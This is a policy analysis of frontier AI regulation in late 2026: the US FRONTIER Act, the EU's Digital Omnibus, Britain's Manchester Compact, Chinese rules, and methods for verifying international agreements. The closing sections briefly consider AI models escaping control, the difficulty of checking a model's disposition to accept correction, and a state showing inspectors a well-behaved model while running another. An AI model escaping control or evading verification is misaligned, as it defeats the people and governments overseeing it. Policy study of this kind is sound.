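Politico reported that Trahan might advance the revised bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Among other changes, the bill would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass the bill in the House, but not to override a veto in either chamber.

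### What the FRONTIER Act would add and remove

The original bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), is stricter in several respects than the state laws it would displace. SB 53 requires a report of stolen weights or loss of control only if somebody is hurt, but the bill's definition of an incident has no such condition. The bill would also count each day of a violation separately, with a penalty of up to $1 million, whereas SB 53 leaves it to a court to decide how to count violations.

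The bill also divides developers into tiers by both spending and revenue, measured over three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. These thresholds would cover many companies too young to meet California's revenue test, but a start-up that had raised $5 billion and had no revenue would still fall outside the upper tiers.

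Very large developers would have to hire an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department and give it unredacted records. The assessor would report at least every six months, to the department and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit the findings first. Assessors would be immune from most lawsuits over a disaster involving a model they had reviewed. This immunity might persuade more firms to enter the new profession, but it would also free assessors from one of the pressures that keep financial auditors careful.

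They would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is very hard to specify, because two competent assessors could agree on every test result and still disagree about how many cured patients would justify a one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that the bill leaves companies to make this judgement first, even though they have a strong incentive to release the model.

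The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such limits. The section would also be the only lawful way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on that ground, which would make it harder to repeat the June 2026 use of export controls against Anthropic. An administration could still try to describe the danger as something other than an imminent catastrophic risk.

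The preemption clause covers more companies than the bill regulates, which is a serious flaw. The federal duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but Section 9 stops states from imposing new catastrophic-risk duties on any company that builds an AI model. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would therefore need no federal report, and California could not lower its own threshold to require one. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold by rule. The summary mentions no power to lower it, although the threshold needs to fall as algorithms improve.

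Two parts of the wording are also uncertain. Section 9 blocks "new substantive obligations" without defining "new", so California could argue that SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes no new ones. Trahan's office evidently disagrees, since its summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. The part on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not they are catastrophic, so it might block a state rule requiring developers of medical chatbots to report harm to patients. ARI probably had such cases in mind when it warned that the clause could reach laws protecting patients and consumers.

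The bill's timing would leave another gap. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that preemption would start at once, while the market for assessors would take years to develop. Suppose the bill became law on 1 March 2027. The department would have until late August to write the licensing rules. If it licensed the first suitable assessor in March 2028, very large developers could wait until March 2029 to hire one. Meanwhile, preemption would have displaced the Illinois audits due to begin in January 2028. The bill's separate annual compliance audit for large developers might fill some of that gap, but it would check only whether a company followed its own framework.

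ARI notes that the bill also gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. California's whistleblower protections would arguably survive, because they cover what employees report and the clause covers what developers disclose, but a company would probably argue otherwise.

A federal floor would avoid most of these problems, but it would raise the question of which law is more protective. California defines incidents more narrowly than the federal bill but has stronger whistleblower rules. A court comparing whole laws would have to weigh one difference against the other. Comparing them provision by provision would be easier and would let each state keep whatever it does better, but companies would then have to read both laws together, which is roughly what they hoped to avoid.

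### One national rule or state experiments

Industry's case for a single rule rests mainly on cost. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, 131 of which became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The revenue figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The bill count covers AI legislation of every kind, but only three states have frontier safety laws, and those are similar enough that one framework can satisfy all of them.

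Some conflicts are real, such as Schruers's example of laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. The three frontier laws contain nothing as contradictory, so the example is a stronger argument for harmonising online safety law than for preempting SB 53.

A better argument for federal law is that the federal government is more capable of handling the risk. A catastrophe would cross state borders, and only the federal government has classified intelligence and control over exports. The Institute for Law & AI adds that Congress needs to act because the executive is restricting models through powers that were not designed for AI and give companies no due process. That is a reason to have a federal law, but the law need not stop states from setting stricter rules.

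Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's HB 286, would leave catastrophic risk to the federal government but let states, which he calls "laboratories of democracy", deal with matters such as children's safety and fraud. California's experience supports this view, since it gave Congress a working definition to copy. But the states' frontier laws are mostly alike, which limits what can be learned by comparing them. The useful differences are New York's shorter deadline and power to write rules, and the Illinois audits. None of these has taken effect, so if Congress enacts a ceiling on state laws in 2027, it might end them before anyone has seen how they work.

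States can also respond faster. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build models, and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said. The preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date. If Congress wants a ceiling, it could at least make the clause lapse unless renewed, and delay its start until the federal duties are working.

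Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, suggests that Congress match the strongest state protections. Few states would then have a reason to go further, and companies would get something close to a single rule without a ban on state laws.

### What the EU postponed

The EU already has a single AI law for 27 countries, the AI Act, but has had trouble putting it into practice. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

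| Rules | Previous date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

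Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) lists the Omnibus's aims as simplifying the Act, reducing the regulatory burden and dealing with acknowledged implementation problems. One such problem was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. A hospital could read that a person must be able to oversee its system effectively, but no agreed standard defined "effectively".

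*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, notes that the Omnibus did not roll back any provisions already in force, including the duties on providers of general-purpose models. The Commission's power to fine those providers began on schedule, six days after the Omnibus took effect. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement.

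The delay therefore affected requirements for human oversight of individual decisions, but not disclosure requirements for frontier developers. This is consistent with disclosure being easier to specify than oversight. It may also reflect how many businesses each affects, since thousands of European employers and banks use high-risk systems, while only a handful of companies, most of them American, train the most advanced models.

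The Omnibus does not clearly show that Europe is loosening its rules to keep up with the United States and China. Its aim of cutting burdens fits that explanation, but it also adds two bans, which a government retreating from regulation would be unlikely to do. Unfinished standards would have been a problem even if Europe had no rivals.

### Britain's proposed compact

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will put an international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described ministers as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

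Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out the plan on 30 November 2026. Britain will chair the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it would have four principles:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
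- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good, in fields such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third principles resemble existing laws, so governments could turn them into precise duties fairly quickly. The first is harder to make precise because corrigibility and human oversight are difficult to define. A country could sign it without changing anything, because every developer already says that its models do what people want.

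The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. The Manchester summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham has warned that waiting until then would be too slow. In the year before the Manchester summit, Britain could pass its own law based on the second and third principles, and that law would give other governments a text to copy.

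President Trump is the most obvious obstacle to global standards. In September he told the United Nations that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", hours before Burnham spoke there in favour of such standards, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The White House is wary of any measure that might cause American companies to lose ground to Asian rivals. Trump will still be in office when the G20 leaders meet in Manchester, and G20 agreements are non-binding political statements.

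enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* summarises a Politico report that quotes a senior figure familiar with the British discussions who favours something like a coalition of the willing. Such a group could do some good without Washington, because if Britain, the EU, Japan and India required the same model report, American companies would probably write it to keep those customers. But a coalition of buyers cannot easily govern what a company does with a model before selling it, which is where Burnham thinks the danger of self-improving AI lies.

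Trump's opposition is partial. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how this will work. Still, both governments saw an advantage in endorsing the principle despite distrusting each other, perhaps because neither wants the other's software to start a war by mistake.

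### What China requires

China regulates AI more than Americans usually acknowledge when they argue about rivalry with China. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023 and apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities. During an inspection, it must explain the source, scale and type of its training data and how its algorithms work. Separate rules in force since September 2025 require labels on AI-generated content.

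These duties require disclosure mainly to the state, and much of the concern is with political content. The Interim Measures exempt research and models that a company does not offer to the public, so they might not cover a powerful internal model. Parts of the EU's Act might not cover one either.

The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, lists loss of control as a risk and calls for people to remain in control of AI. The framework is guidance and sets no penalties, but it shows that Chinese officials take the subject seriously enough to discuss it, which matters for anyone who hopes to negotiate with them.

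In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the controls would apply to deploying a restricted model overseas, but not to foreigners using one through a website, app or API. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and future open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

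Such a licensing system could become a safety measure, because officials would know when a developer wanted to send a model's weights abroad and could refuse permission. It could equally serve only to keep valuable technology from competitors. The easier treatment of open-source releases suggests that Beijing intends to keep the influence its free models bring.

### Chinese models inside American companies

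That influence is already considerable. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two U.S. House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. According to The Record, the report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

Suppose an American company wants an agent to handle refunds. If it buys access to a frontier model from a developer in California, that developer has to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. If the company instead downloads a Chinese model and runs it on rented servers, it is not a frontier developer because it hasn't trained a model. The Chinese developer may also fall below the threshold of 10^26 training operations. Even if it doesn't, California's attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company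 with no staff or assets in the United States.

The companies in the report seem to have chosen these models for their price and quality, so this is weak evidence that anyone is trying to avoid American safety rules. More importantly, rules for domestic developers will cover a shrinking share of the market if foreign open-weight models keep gaining users. More burdensome rules, such as a 90-day wait, could speed up this shift by making American models older as well as more expensive.

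The committee chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. Barring contractors from using Chinese models would be fairly easy to enforce, because the government can write the ban into contracts and inspect the software. But the ban would exclude even safe Chinese models and still allow equally dangerous open-weight models from other countries.

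A rule based on how a model is used would treat models more evenly. A regulator could require any company that runs a powerful agent in a hospital or power grid to show that someone independent of the developer has tested the underlying model. Open weights make such a test easier because the assessor does not need the developer's permission. But the assessor would know little about how the developer trained the model, and the rule would not stop a criminal from downloading the same weights.

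### What countries could check about one another

Two countries might both prefer a slower race and still refuse to slow down, for the same reasons as the two companies in the earlier game. Each needs a way to tell whether the other is cheating. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) considers ten methods. Some, such as satellite images, energy monitoring, customs records and whistleblowers, need no cooperation. Inspections of data centres and chip factories require access, and other methods depend on chips that report their own location or use.

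The remote methods work best against large facilities. A data centre with tens of thousands of AI chips needs a big building, cooling equipment and a power supply that is hard to hide. Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are processing. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check that the records accounted for the snapshots.

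A rough calculation shows how random inspections would work and how they could fail. It assumes that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A country has a million such chips and secretly trains a model over 60 days. During the run, inspectors choose 100 chips at random from a complete list. The first row uses 10^26 operations. Each later row assumes another year of better algorithms, which Ho and colleagues estimated would cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of six.

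| Years from now | Chips needed | Power | Chance that inspectors find at least one of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48,000 | 67 MW | 99% |
| 1 | 8,000 | 11 MW | 55% |
| 2 | 1,300 | 1.8 MW | 12% |
| 3 | 220 | 0.3 MW | 2% |

Inspectors could sample more chips, but in the third year they would need to sample about 230 times as many to have the same chance of detecting a training run as at the start. By then, the hardware for the run would fit in a small room. This problem matters most for an agreement that tries to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability. An agreement that limited only the largest training runs of the day would remain easier to check, because those runs would still need huge clusters.

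The complete list of chips is another weak point. American export licences show the US government some of what China buys. Records released in November 2026 showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped as of May. But Lau and colleagues describe allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, helped provide restricted chips to China. The Commerce Department also had to write a rule on Chinese developers renting computing power in other countries. A count of every chip in China would miss what those developers run abroad, and American records don't cover chips that China makes itself.

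*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) is more hopeful. It finds that countries could eventually verify compliance by combining six largely independent approaches, based on security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people such as whistleblowers. A country would have to defeat all six to cheat undetected. However, many of these technologies do not yet exist or have never faced a serious attack, and the study covers only work that uses thousands of high-end chips.

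Satellites cannot detect a better algorithm, which may fit in a few pages of notes. A model's disposition to accept correction is just as hard to check from abroad. METR's staff could not settle much simpler questions about Anthropic after 11 weeks with access to the company's internal data, and a rival government would probably get far less access. The other side might also show it a well-behaved model and use a different one. The agreement between Trump and Xi is similarly hard to verify, because a weapon that waits for a human order can look identical to one that needs only a software update to fire by itself.

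Countries could start with promises that are easier to check, such as declaring their largest data centres, and set up a direct line for warning each other about an escaped model. Such warnings would be useful even without verification, because a government whose model had escaped would often want help in stopping it. Britain has also offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute. That could help a government with no evaluators of its own to test a model on sale in its territory, but it would not get evaluators into a laboratory in California or Hangzhou without the owner's consent.
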